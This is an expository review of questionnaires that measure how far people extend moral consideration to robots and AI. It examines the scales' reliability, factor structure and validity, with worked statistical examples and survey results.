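# Scales that measure moral consideration of robots and AI, and how valid they are

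## What the scales are meant to measure and how a scale is tested

Psychologists and researchers in human-robot interaction use questionnaires to find out how far people think robots and AI systems deserve moral consideration. Giving an entity moral consideration means treating its interests as mattering for its own sake, and not just because of how its treatment affects an owner or onlookers. A moral patient is an entity that people can wrong, and a moral agent is one that can do wrong. Most adult humans are both, while a newborn is only a patient. A person's moral circle is the boundary around all the entities to which they give moral consideration. In *Moral expansiveness short form*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) trace this image to the philosopher Peter Singer, who in 1981 treated entities as either inside or outside the circle, but they treat membership as a matter of degree.

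Researchers began studying machines late, and have mostly studied them as agents. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that studies of the decisions of self-driving cars and of people's trust in the moral choices of AI have outpaced studies of moral consideration for AI. Researchers who study moral consideration for machines either add a robot or an AI to a general moral circle scale, such as the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES), or write a scale specifically for machines, such as the Moral Concern for Robots Scale (MCRS) and the Perceived Moral Patiency scale (PMP). The term "artificial entity" covers all of these machines, from a cleaning robot to a digital copy of a human brain.

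### Mind, wrongs, weight and rights

A researcher studying whether people care about machines can ask at least four different things: whether a machine has a mind, whether people can wrong it, how much it counts compared with a human, and what rights or protection it should have. The table below gives a sample question for each, with one imaginary respondent's answers in the last column. The questions on mind, wrongs and rights come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, a project of the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey. The question comparing a machine with a human comes from the MES, and its wording is an example given in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021).

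| What is at issue | Sample question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist … are sentient?" | No |
| Wrongs | "Torturing robots/AIs is wrong." | Agree |
| Weight against a human | "In which circle of moral concern would you put the following entities?" | A fellow citizen in the inner circle, a robot at the fringes |
| Rights | "I support granting legal rights to robots/AIs." | Disagree |

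Her answers are consistent. The AIMS definition of "robots/AIs" includes entities that may exist only in the future, such as virtual copies of human brains, so she may believe that no machine feels anything today but that torturing one that did would be wrong. She may think that a robot's interests count a little, but far less than a fellow citizen's. She may also want people to treat machines decently without wanting courts to enforce it.

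Real respondents divide in the same way. In 2023, Anthis and colleagues found that 18.8% of US adults thought some existing AI was sentient, while 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. Yet 60.7% agreed that torturing robots or AIs is wrong, and only 26.8% supported legal rights for them. The figures for torture and rights come from one sample, so if both are percentages of the same respondents, at least a third condemned torture without supporting rights. More strangely, only 36.2% agreed that robots and AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle, although on the definitions above anything that people can wrong is already in it. Either many respondents do not use "moral circle" as psychologists do, or some object to torturing a robot for reasons that have little to do with the robot, such as what cruelty does to the person who practises it.

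Granting that an AI has a mind does not settle the other questions either. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024, and asked them to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience (that it could perceive and feel). Of the public, 48% then agreed that the law should protect it from harm, 49% that people should treat it the same as other people, and 36% that it should have some civil and political rights. Far more, 77%, agreed that it should be accountable for its actions, so these respondents more readily saw such a system as an agent than as a patient. The survey also asked whose welfare society should protect for its own sake. Animals drew 91% agreement, business corporations 49%, AI with subjective experience 43%, and AI without it 22%. Support for protecting AI was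 therefore about twice as high when the AI was said to have subjective experience, but still less than half the support for protecting animals.

### Items, scores and reliability

Researchers want to measure an attitude that nobody can observe directly, which psychologists call a construct. A scale is a set of questions or statements, called items, that are supposed to reflect the construct. Respondents rate each item, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher adds up or averages the ratings into a total score. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) explains that using several items lets researchers separate the errors peculiar to each item from what the items have in common. This is especially important for questions about machines. In the AIMS survey, 60.7% condemned torturing robots and AIs, but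 only 29.7% thought it wrong to re-program them without their consent, so a researcher who asked only one of these questions could have found the public sympathetic or indifferent, depending on which one they chose.

Reliability is the consistency of a score. One test of it is to give the same people the scale twice. Far more often researchers report Cronbach's alpha, which they can compute from a single sitting. In the standardised form that Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, sets out,

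alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when the answers to one item tell you nothing about the answers to the other.) Three items with an average correlation of .75 give 2.25 / 2.50, or .90. Twelve items with an average correlation of only .25 give 3.00 / 3.75, or .80. Researchers commonly accept .70 and prefer .80 or more, so both scales pass, although the items of the longer one have rather little to do with each other. Length makes up for the weak correlations.

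With enough items, alpha can also be high for a scale that measures unrelated things. Suppose that six of the twelve items ask whether machines have minds, the other six ask whether the law should protect them, and the items correlate at .55 within each block and at zero across the blocks. Of the 66 pairs of items, 30 correlate at .55 and 36 at zero, so the average correlation is .25 and alpha is .80 again. Yet someone who fully agrees with the items about minds and fully rejects those about laws gets the same total as someone with the opposite views. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of dementia questionnaires, repeats a similar, older calculation by Cortina. With three independent dimensions and correlations of .30 within each, alpha is .28 for six items and .64 for eighteen.

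A high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing, though researchers often assume it does. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes a study that took values between .90 and .92 as a sign that its scale "is measuring one construct". This is backwards because, as *Scale validation in applied health research* points out, alpha estimates reliability accurately only if the items already measure the same construct.

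Items that repeat the same idea also inflate alpha. Alkhadim took three items about students' ambition, two of them near-paraphrases (wanting to do better than other students and wanting to do well compared to others in the class), and removed the estimated effect of shared meaning from the correlations between the items. Alpha fell from .90 to .79. The exact size of the drop deserves little weight, since the data came from 37 students and the correction treats an index of word similarity as if it were a correlation between answers. But the direction is hard to dispute, and a scale made up of six versions of "it is wrong to hurt a robot" will have a very high alpha.

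### Factor analysis

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many things a scale measures. A factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for answers to a group of items rising and falling together. In the simplest model, a person's answer to an item equals the item's loading times the person's position on the factor, plus error. When answers and factor positions are in standard units, the loading is the correlation between the item and the factor, and the correlation between two items should equal the product of their loadings. For example, items that load at .80 and .70 should correlate at .56.

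In the twelve-item example, factor analysis detects two separate blocks of items that alpha does not reveal. Items within each block correlate at .55, which implies loadings of about .74, because .74 × .74 is about .55. If a single factor lay behind all twelve items, a mind item and a law item would also correlate at .55. They correlate at zero, so the one-factor model is wrong, and a two-factor model fits perfectly.

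In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher does not specify in advance which items belong together. Software extracts factors from the shared variation in the answers, and the researcher decides how many to keep, often by comparing them with factors extracted from random data. The researcher then drops weak items. Boateng and colleagues call loadings below .30 inadequate because such an item shares less than a tenth of its variance with the factor (.30 squared is .09), and they report a common recommendation to keep items that load at .40 or above. An item that loads on two factors may also be dropped.

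The result is only a hypothesis about the structure, and many developers stop there. The next step is confirmatory factor analysis, ideally on a new sample. The researcher now states beforehand which items belong to which factor, fixes every other loading at zero, and measures how far the correlations that the model implies depart from the ones in the data. That misfit is a chi-square statistic (χ²). Because it grows with the size of the sample, researchers convert it into fit indices, two of which matter for the scales about machines:

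RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df·(N − 1))]

TLI = (χ₀²/df₀ − χ²/df) / (χ₀²/df₀ − 1)

N is the number of respondents. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of correlations the model has to explain minus the number of quantities it can adjust. For twelve items and one factor, that is 66 − 12 = 54. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower values are better. The Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) compares the model with a baseline, marked here with a zero, in which all items are unrelated, and higher values are better. If 500 people answer the twelve items, the baseline has a χ² of 2,000 on 66 degrees of freedom, and the one-factor model has a χ² of 108 on 54, then RMSEA is .045 and TLI is .97. The usual cut-offs for good fit are an RMSEA of .06 or less and a TLI of .95 or more. An RMSEA between .05 and .08 counts as fair and one above .10 as poor,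 while a TLI below .90 generally means that the model needs improvement.

These cut-offs are conventions. The researcher also names each factor, and good fit does not show that the name is right. Items can correlate because they are worded similarly, and a factor labeled "moral patiency" may mostly measure liking for robots.

### Kinds of validity

Whether the label is right is a question of validity, the extent to which a scale measures the construct it was built to measure.

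*Content validity* means that a scale's items cover the whole construct and nothing else. Evidence for it comes from people's judgments, and Boateng and colleagues recommend ratings from five to seven experts, plus interviews in which members of the target population explain how they understood each question. The statement about torturing robots may measure something outside the construct if people endorse it because they dislike cruelty in general.

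Evidence for *convergent validity* is a correlation with other measures of the same thing, or of something closely related in theory. The ten-entity short form of the MES, which lists no machine, correlated at .36 to .38 with feeling at one with humanity, feeling connected to nature, and valuing the welfare of all. Crimston and colleagues count this as support, but it is limited support because correlations of that size leave more than 85% of the variance unshared.

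*Discriminant validity* requires that a scale not correlate too highly with measures of other things. The short form passed an easy test, with correlations of .02 to .04 with extraversion, emotional stability and self-esteem, which nobody had reason to expect it to track. A harder test is against a closely related concept. For machines that concept is mind perception, how far people attribute thinking and feeling to an entity, which *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* describes as closely tied to moral consideration. The two should correlate, but if they correlate almost perfectly, the moral scale is just measuring mind perception again. One working rule, which *The attitudes to inclusion and Teacher Efficacy for Inclusive Practices scales* applies to teachers' attitudes, is that factors should correlate below .80.

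*Predictive validity* means that scores predict a separate judgment, choice or act. The best evidence is behaviour that the researcher observes later, but such evidence is rare. Crimston and colleagues report correlations of .19 to .30 between the short form and three outcomes, so the scale accounts for 4% to 9% of the variation in each. One outcome was how many people, chimpanzees or redwood trees an evil dictator would have to threaten before the respondent would die in their place. All three were measured with hypothetical questions in the same sitting as the scale. Reliability also limits these correlations, because no correlation between two measures can exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The short form correlated with itself at .61 over five weeks, so its correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome could be at most .78. Comparisons between countries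 or years also require measurement invariance, meaning that the scale works in the same way in each group.

### Why the scores matter

Other writers already rely on these numbers. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which argues for basing the moral standing of AI on relationships, cites the PMP, a scale for social robots. It takes the PMP results to suggest that the public reasons about AI from relational and behavioural cues rather than from verified consciousness. A factor analysis alone could not establish that, because it shows which answers correlate, not what people based them on. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) asked people to judge how wrong it would be to harm various AIs. It offers the results to designers who want to know, for instance, whether users will give more moral consideration to a more cooperative chatbot. Anthis and colleagues draw advice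 for designers and policymakers from the AIMS survey.

All of this assumes that ratings are linked to what people go on to do. Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey answers may not reflect real-world behaviour and priorities. Anthis and colleagues accept that attitudes and behaviour often differ, as when people who worry about their privacy do little to protect it online, but they deny that this makes attitudes unimportant. Many people who never recycled while it was optional vote to make it compulsory. Similarly, a score might predict how someone would vote on a law to protect AI systems but be almost useless for predicting how that person treats the chatbots they use.

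## Moral circle scales and rankings that include robots or AI

Psychologists designed the general moral circle scales to compare concern for people, animals and nature, and added machines later, if at all. Depending on the scale, respondents tick entities on a list, choose the outermost ring they care about, sort entities into zones, rank them, or divide points among them. These differences in format affect what an answer about a robot can mean.

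### Checklists and the ring item

Laham (2009), in *Expanding the moral circle*, gave participants a checklist of entities and asked which ones they felt obliged to show moral concern for. Some participants marked the entities to include, and others marked the ones to exclude. The two tasks are logically equivalent, but across three studies the people who marked exclusions had larger moral circles. The framing also affected later moral judgments, including ratings of out-groups.

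One likely reason is that people leave an entity unmarked when they are unsure about it. An unmarked entity counts as outside the circle when participants mark what to include, and inside it when they mark what to exclude. If so, the effect should be large for AI, since many people are unsure whether any existing AI is sentient. Two research teams using the same list but opposite instructions could report very different levels of public support for including AI. A checklist also cannot distinguish someone who thinks a robot matters slightly from someone who thinks it matters as much as a child.

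The ring item is a single question about how far a person's concern extends. Cutler, Nitschke and colleagues (2021), in *Older adults across the globe exhibit increased prosocial behavior*, asked it of 46,576 people in 67 countries as one of 19 trait measures. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, list all sixteen rings. The first nine contain only humans, from "all of your immediate family" to all people on all continents. Ring 10 adds mammals, ring 11 other vertebrates, ring 12 the remaining animals on Earth, ring 13 alien animals, ring 14 plants, and ring 15 natural but inert things such as rocks. Ring 16 is "all things in existence".

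None of the rings explicitly includes machines. Rings 14 and 15 cover only living and natural things, so AI is first included at ring 16, one step after rocks. A respondent who would give moral consideration to a sentient AI but not to a rock therefore cannot answer accurately, and someone who picks ring 16 may never have thought about machines. The item also assumes that everyone's concern expands in the same order, which is false even for living things. Many people care more about an apple tree than about a murderer, but "all people" comes five rings before plants.

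### How the Moral Expansiveness Scale works

*Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2016) kept the list of entities but replaced the yes-or-no choice with four zones. Respondents place each of 30 entities in the inner circle (3 points), the outer circle (2), the fringes of moral concern (1) or outside the moral boundary (0). The total runs from 0 to 90.

Each zone is defined by both concern and duty. Entities in the inner circle deserve the highest concern, and the respondent feels personally responsible for how they are treated. Those in the outer circle deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation. Those at the fringes deserve minimal concern and the respondent has no obligation to them, while concern for anything outside the boundary would be "extreme or nonsensical". Crimston and colleagues combined concern and duty deliberately, because they wanted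 the scale to reflect a willingness to make sacrifices for others. This combination is awkward for machines, because none of the four zones fits someone who thinks that the suffering of a sentient AI would matter a great deal but that preventing it is the job of the company that runs the system.

Different wording can avoid the problem. In one experiment, *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* (Song, Klebl and Bastian, 2023) kept the original scale's 30 entities but asked people how much moral concern they felt for each, from 1 to 7, without mentioning obligation or responsibility. Someone could easily rate an AI higher on this version than on the original without having changed their views.

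The 30 entities comprise three from each of ten categories: family and friends, the in-group, out-groups, revered people (such as a soldier), stigmatised people (such as a refugee), villains (such as a terrorist), highly sentient animals (such as a chimpanzee), less sentient animals (such as a bee), plants, and environments (such as a coral reef). None of the 30 is artificial. The original list also had an "objects" category, with entities such as rocks, but Crimston and colleagues dropped it because most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of objects and because the category's alpha was only .54. Dropping it was reasonable for rocks, but many respondents would class a robot as an object, so the developers removed the category closest to machines. Their evidence for the scale therefore covers only people, other living things and landscapes.

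A version for children still included objects. Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018), in *The developmental origins of moral concern*, asked 151 children aged 4 to 10 to place 24 pictures on three circles according to how much they cared about each. The children cared more about objects than about villains, and older children cared less about plates than younger ones. So people can answer such questions about objects, at least when asked how much they "care". But a child can care about a plate because she likes it, without thinking anyone could wrong it. The same may be true of an adult who is fond of a robot.

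### What the scale predicts

Crimston and colleagues tested the MES in six studies, five with US adults recruited online and one with Australian psychology students.

| Study | People analysed | Outcome | Correlation with MES total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | None (reliability only; alpha .92) | – |
| 2 | 119 | Putting distant people before national interests | .42 |
| | | Putting animals and the environment before national interests | .44 |
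| | | Willingness to donate a kidney | .25 |
| | | Willingness to give money to animal and environmental causes | .35 |
| 3 | 289 | Willingness to die to save others | .25 |
| 4 | 91 | Willingness to die to save others | .27 |
| 5 | 87 | Willingness to die to save others | .23 |
| 6 | 89 | Joining a campaign for a chimpanzee's legal rights | .29 |

In Study 2, for example, participants weighed making medicines available overseas against having the best hospitals in the world at home. Studies 3 to 5 used the dilemma about the dictator, with eight possible beneficiaries ranging from people in the respondent's hometown to ants and coral reefs. In Study 3, the MES total correlated positively with willingness to die for all eight (.11 to .24), though only marginally significantly for ants. A measure of feeling connected to nature predicted sacrifice for chimpanzees and coral reefs but not for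 any group of people. These results are the best evidence that the MES total reflects some general breadth of concern.

In Studies 2 to 5, the MES explained a further 2% to 8% of the variation in each outcome after Crimston and colleagues controlled for demographics and for measures such as empathy, values or perceived warmth. Study 4 is the most relevant to machines because its participants also rated how capable each of the 30 entities was of feeling fear and pain. People who attributed more feeling to the entities had higher MES totals (.30), but these ratings were almost unrelated to willingness to die for others (.06). So for people, animals and plants, the MES measures more than mind perception.

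Only Study 6 measured behavior. After completing the scale, students could write in support of a campaign to make a chimpanzee called Tommy a legal person. They got no extra course credit, and the researchers warned them that success might disrupt animal farming. Each additional point on the MES multiplied the odds of taking part by 1.06, so a student one standard deviation (11.55 points) above another had about twice the odds. But with only 89 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between .09 and .47. The finding on self-sacrifice is more secure, because Crimston and colleagues found almost the same correlation (.24) in a new sample two years later.

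The average totals are less dependable than the correlations. Studies 1 and 2 recruited from the same platform and used the same instructions, yet the average total was 44.2 in one and 54.1 in the other. That gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size, and has no obvious explanation. The averages in the other four studies were between 44 and 48. Such a shift can leave correlations unchanged, because they depend on how people score relative to one another. But a ten-point rise between two surveys would be weak evidence that a population's moral circle had grown.

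### The ten-entity short form

To save time, Crimston and colleagues later reduced the scale to ten entities, one from each category. They gave the full MES to 143 people, ran a separate factor analysis on the three entities in each category, and kept the one with the highest loading. The resulting scale, the MESx, consists of a family member, a fellow citizen, somebody with different religious beliefs, a charity worker, a "mentally challenged individual", a murderer, a dolphin, a fish, an old-growth forest and an apple tree.

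Each of the ten analyses produced a single factor, but this was not a real test because a one-factor model with only three items has zero degrees of freedom and normally fits perfectly. Separate analyses also don't show whether the ten chosen entities belong together.

In their main comparison of the two versions, Crimston and colleagues randomly gave 518 US adults either the full MES or the short form, the MESx. The full MES correlated at .31 with putting distant people before national interests, and the MESx at .19. The correlations were .34 and .30 for animals and the environment, and .24 and .27 for self-sacrifice. None of these three differences was statistically significant, though with roughly 260 people per version, the study could easily have missed a real drop from .31 to .19. The MESx had a clear advantage in being less tied to economic conservatism, with a correlation of −.08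 compared with −.25 for the full MES, probably because it leaves out politically charged entities such as refugees, terrorists and national leaders.

The MESx's reliability has varied across samples. Alpha was .84 among the 143 people whose answers determined which entities were kept in the scale. When Song and colleagues used the MESx, alpha was .76 among 288 Australian students but only .58 among 197 US adults. By the standardised formula for alpha, the average correlations between entities were about .34, .24 and .12 respectively. In the US sample, a person's answer about one entity was therefore a very weak predictor of their answer about another.

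A defender of the scale could say that alpha is the wrong test. Someone's wealth is the sum of their house, savings and car, even if these are only weakly correlated, and moral expansiveness may be a similar sum rather than a single attitude behind all the answers. Some results support this view. In Study 1 of the MES, concern for highly sentient animals correlated at .81 with concern for less sentient ones, but concern for out-groups correlated at only .15 with concern for environments, and concern for villains was almost unrelated to concern for anything nonhuman. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People* reports that even human targets fall into four groups in Chinese samples, a structure that fitted acceptably in two further studies and less well in a third. But if the total is just a sum, its meaning depends on which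 entities are included, and 18 of the 30 on the MES are human and none is a machine.

### Adding a robot or an AI

Researchers have added machines to the list. In *Preliminary Investigation of Moral Expansiveness for Robots*, Nomura, Otsubo and Kanda (2018) used the idea of moral expansiveness to study whether people extend moral care to robots. Nomura then worked on the MCRS, a scale made up entirely of statements about robots.

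One advantage of an added item is that readers can compare its score with those of familiar entities. On the MESx's 0-to-3 scale, US adults gave a family member an average of 2.98, a person with different religious beliefs 1.72, a dolphin 1.48, a fish 1.28, an apple tree 1.08 and a murderer 0.71. If a robot averaged 0.9, readers would know that people rank it below an apple tree. An average agreement of 3.1 out of 7 with a statement about robots is much harder to interpret.

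But a low score can have more than one cause. Crimston and colleagues ask whether people put villains outside the boundary because they deny that villains have feelings or because they think villains deserve punishment. The second reason seems far more likely for a murderer, while an apple tree presumably scores low because people doubt it has feelings. An AI could score low for either reason. A respondent who considers it a mindless tool and one who fears it as a dangerous rival would both give it 0, but evidence that the AI can suffer might change only the first respondent's answer.

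The total score causes more trouble. Suppose a researcher adds "robot" and "AI" to the MESx, making twelve entities and a maximum score of 36. Two imaginary respondents, Ann and Ben, answer as follows.

| Entity | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Family member | 3 | 3 |
| Fellow citizen | 2 | 2 |
| Somebody with different religious beliefs | 2 | 1 |
| Charity worker | 2 | 2 |
| Mentally challenged individual | 2 | 2 |
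| Murderer | 0 | 0 |
| Dolphin | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 1 | 0 |
| Old-growth forest | 2 | 0 |
| Apple tree | 1 | 0 |
| *Original ten entities* | *17* | *11* |
| Robot | 0 | 3 |
| AI | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **17** | **17** |

Ann and Ben have identical totals, even though Ann gives machines no moral consideration and Ben gives them as much as he gives his family. Ann's 17 points on the original ten entities are close to the average of 16.6 in Song and colleagues' US sample. Ben is more unusual, but a study of AI needs to identify respondents like him.

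In practice, most people may put both machines at or near 0. The twelve-entity total would then be little more than the old MESx score, and if it predicted support for protecting AI, the prediction might come entirely from answers about the other entities, such as fish and forests. In the children's study, average concern across all 24 pictures did not significantly predict how many stickers the children gave to other children (a correlation of .09, with age held constant), but concern for humans did (.17). The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction, since answers about the entities that stand to benefit should be more useful than answers about all entities.

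The obvious solution is to report the machine items separately and, if the question is whether broad moral concern extends to AI, to correlate them with the total for the other ten items. This is less precise, because one item with four possible answers is a crude measure, and a second adds little if respondents treat "robot" and "AI" as synonyms.

Data cleaning can also distort the result. Crimston and colleagues excluded participants who rated villains above family or in-group members, reasoning that they could not have taken the task seriously. A researcher who applied the same logic to machines would exclude anyone, such as Ben, who rated a robot above a fellow citizen.

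### Rankings

Researchers get an order of entities from the MES by sorting the average scores. Each respondent can put everything in the inner circle. In a true ranking, respondents must order the entities themselves, usually without ties, so moving one up means moving another down.

The advantage of a ranking is that it removes differences in how generously people use a scale. Someone who gives everything 3 and someone who gives everything 1 may have the same priorities, and a ranking would show this. But a ranking doesn't measure how much anyone cares. Suppose that a woman's concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 10 for her family, 6 for dolphins, 4 for AI and 3 for forests. If her concern for forests rises to 5, AI drops from third place to last, although her concern for AI hasn't changed. A researcher who saw only the two rankings might conclude that she had come to care less about AI.

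Rankings also produce negative correlations automatically. The ranks of k entities always add up to the same number (78 for twelve entities), so their sum does not vary between people. If every rank has the same variance v, and r is the average correlation between two ranks, the variance of the sum is

k·v + k(k − 1)·r·v

Setting this to zero gives r = −1/(k − 1). If people rank entities at random, the ranks of any two entities will therefore correlate at −.09 when there are twelve entities and −.33 when there are four. A correlation of −.33 between the ranks of AI and animals in a four-entity ranking would not be evidence that people who favour AI care less about animals. Alpha is also undefined at this value of r, because the denominator of its formula, 1 + (k − 1)·r, is zero, and there is no total score whose reliability it could estimate.

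### Fixed pools of moral concern

Dividing a fixed pool shows how much more one entity gets than another, which ranks cannot show, but the shares must add up to a constant. Waytz and colleagues asked 131 people to distribute a limited number of "moral units" over the sixteen rings. More conservative people gave a larger share to humans (a correlation of .32). The correlation for nonhumans was necessarily −.32, because whatever did not go to humans went to nonhumans, which makes the correlation between the two shares exactly −1.

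Waytz and colleagues also computed a circle score by multiplying the units in each ring by the ring's number and adding up the results. This score has the same problem as the Ann and Ben example. If people had ten units to allocate, someone who gave five to immediate family (ring 1) and five to all things in existence (ring 16) would score 5 + 80 = 85. Someone who gave five to the people on her continent (ring 8) and five to all people (ring 9) would also score 40 + 45 = 85, though only the first person gave any units to a category that includes AI.

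The argument for fixed pools is that real moral choices involve limited resources. Money spent on protecting AI systems cannot also go to protecting animals, and a respondent who calls everything supremely important has not set any priorities. Waytz and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that people distribute empathy and moral concern as if more for one meant less for another. But they call the limit an artificial constraint, and in a second study they let 263 people hand out as many units as they liked. Conservatism still correlated with the share given to humans, but only at .14. It was unrelated to the number of units given to humans (.04) or to nonhumans (.04). So conservatives and liberals had different priorities, but there was no sign that conservatives cared less about nonhumans in absolute terms. The lack of a difference in amounts is fairly weak evidence, however, because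 one person's ten units may express as much concern as another's thousand.

The reply to this defence is that concern, unlike time and money, need not be limited. In Study 1 of the MES, where respondents could express as much concern as they liked, concern for out-groups correlated at .36 with concern for highly sentient animals. A fixed stock of concern would tend to make such correlations negative. Some of this may only show that certain people use the upper zones more freely, but comparisons between groups also suggest that concern is not fixed. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* compares ordinary people with two kinds of altruists. "Extraordinary altruists", who help strangers, expressed more concern than the ordinary group for every category of people beyond friends and family, and about the same concern for friends and family. Effective altruists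 also expressed more concern for these more distant people, but less for friends and family. Wider concern therefore comes at the expense of close relationships for only some people, but a fixed pool would make it look like a trade-off for everyone.

A fixed pool of units can therefore show how people would divide a budget between AI systems and other claimants. But it is a poor measure of whether they think an AI matters at all, because someone who thinks it does may still give all the units to her children.

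## Scales written specifically for robots and AI

Adding a robot to the Moral Expansiveness Scale yields only one crude item about machines. Scales written for machines have 8 to 30 items, so researchers can detect smaller differences between people and test which answers correlate. But researchers can't use them to compare machines with the other entities on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, such as dolphins and murderers, and the meaning of a score depends on which statements the developers chose to write. Few developers wrote about pain, while some wrote about conversation and respect and others about trade unions and juries.

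### The Moral Concern for Robots Scale

Nomura, Kanda and Yamada introduced the Moral Concern for Robots Scale (MCRS) in *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots* (2019), a two-page conference paper. They wanted to measure three beliefs: that robots have moral standing, that people ought to care about them morally, and that they are worth protecting. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, most people think a cathedral merits protection, but few think it has moral standing. In an online survey of 200 people, MCRS scores predicted how prosocially people intended to act.

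That result is less impressive if the items already ask people what they would do, and at least some of them do. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reworded 30 MCRS items so that they all began "I would", and twelve of the originals had begun "I wouldn't". People who have just said they would treat robots kindly will probably say so again when asked about their intentions in slightly different words.

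The researchers gave the reworded items to 99 people who had just played a puzzle game with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Alpha was .87, which a 30-item scale reaches with an average inter-item correlation of only about .18. Scores correlated at .41 with mind perception and at .60 with the Godspeed questionnaire, which rates a robot's humanlikeness, likeability and similar qualities. The reworded MCRS therefore did not simply duplicate the measure of mind perception. Its stronger correlation with people's general impression of NAO would be expected if it partly measured how much they liked the robot.

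The rebuilt 2025 MCRS has three factors and is based on much more data, from three surveys of 500 people each. A common rule of thumb calls for ten respondents per item, so 200 people are enough for 20 items and 500 are enough for 50. Because the items have changed, scores on the 2019 and 2025 versions are not comparable, and researchers who report MCRS results need to specify which version they used.

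### The Perceived Moral Patiency scale

Before building the PMP with Bowman, Banks asked people with little experience of social robots for stories about how humans might treat one morally or immorally (*From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, 2021). She sorted the answers by moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on a handful of intuitive concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and, in later versions, liberty. The most common theme under care was engaging with the robot, for example by being polite or making conversation (126 cases), followed by affirming it as a person (92) and guarding it from damage (75). Under harm, the most common theme was physical attack (131).

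A later analysis of the same material, *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, covered 1,395 stories from 465 people and distinguished 36 forms of patiency. The presence of these forms differed little between robots of different shapes, so the same items may well suit both a humanoid and a robot dog. However, all the stories were about social robots, so they cannot show whether the items also suit software.

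Banks and Bowman published the Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP) in 2023. They define perceived moral patiency as "the extent to which robots warrant moral consideration". The scale's entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, lists its 18 items, three for each moral foundation.

| Foundation | "This robot should …" |
|---|---|
| Care | "have its opinions considered"; "be engaged in conversation"; "be helped to achieve its goals" |
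| Fairness | "be treated as an equal"; "have advocates for equal rights"; "be treated as humans are treated" |
| Authority | "be respected"; "be admired for its skills"; "be obeyed" |
| Loyalty | "have someone who always has their back"; "have a devoted protector"; "have humans support its purpose" |
| Purity | "be protected from violent or lewd media"; "be protected from the harsh realities of humanity"; "only be allowed to consume wholesome information" |
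| Liberty | "be programmed to be free"; "be freed from control by others"; "be given free reign" |

Over three studies, Banks and Bowman found six factors that match the six foundations, both when people rated robots in principle and when they rated a robot in context. The six-factor model could have failed to fit, because the 18 items have 153 correlations between them and the model has only 33 adjustable quantities (18 loadings and 15 correlations between factors). That leaves 120 degrees of freedom, whereas the three-item analyses behind the MESx had none.

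Some items are strange, however. The authority foundation is about people feeling obliged to respect legitimate superiors. Banks and Bowman turned this into an obligation to respect the robot, which makes the robot the superior. Someone who cares a great deal about authority may think that robots should obey humans, and will therefore score low. The item measures where she would place the robot in a hierarchy, and she could place it at the bottom but still think it wrong to mistreat it.

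Other items conflict with each other. If a robot should "only be allowed to consume wholesome information", somebody must control it, so it cannot also have free rein. Someone who sees the robot as a child who needs protection will endorse the purity items and reject the liberty items, while someone who sees it as an oppressed adult will do the reverse, though both may care about it equally. Only a person who agrees with both sets can get the highest total score, so the six separate scores are easier to interpret than their sum.

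Surprisingly, none of the PMP's 18 items states that hurting or damaging the robot is wrong, although physical attack was the largest theme in the stories about harm. The care items instead resemble the stories about engaging with a robot and affirming it. A respondent who thinks of a robot as a simple creature that has no opinions or goals but must not be hurt would agree with almost none of the care items.

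### The Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale

Philosophers and lawyers disagree widely about robot rights. Mays, Cummings and Katz (2024) argue that, without agreed principles, public attitudes should be an important part of the discussion, but few studies had measured them. Their exploratory factor analysis found three factors, which they named rights, responsibilities and capabilities. These factors related to other measures as theory would suggest. According to the HRI Scale Database, the final version has 30 items answered on a seven-point scale, with 19 on rights, 5 on responsibilities and 6 on capabilities.

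The rights items are ambitious. They include allowing robots to vote, serve on juries, form trade unions, marry other robots and adopt them, and giving them free time, payment for their work and a say in their software updates. Someone who thinks torturing a robot would be monstrous, but who would not let it vote or marry, could reject nearly all of these items and score near the bottom. The AIMS answers on torture and legal rights suggest that this combination of views is common. Like the PMP, the scale has no item on cruelty. The closest is the right to sue "anyone who commits crimes against them", which people can endorse only if they already accept that crimes against robots are possible.

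Respondents could also agree with some of the rights without giving robots moral consideration. The law lets companies sue, hold patents and receive payment mostly because this is useful to people, and a respondent could support copyright for robots for the same reason. That reason would hardly apply to marriage, so agreement means different things for different rights within this factor.

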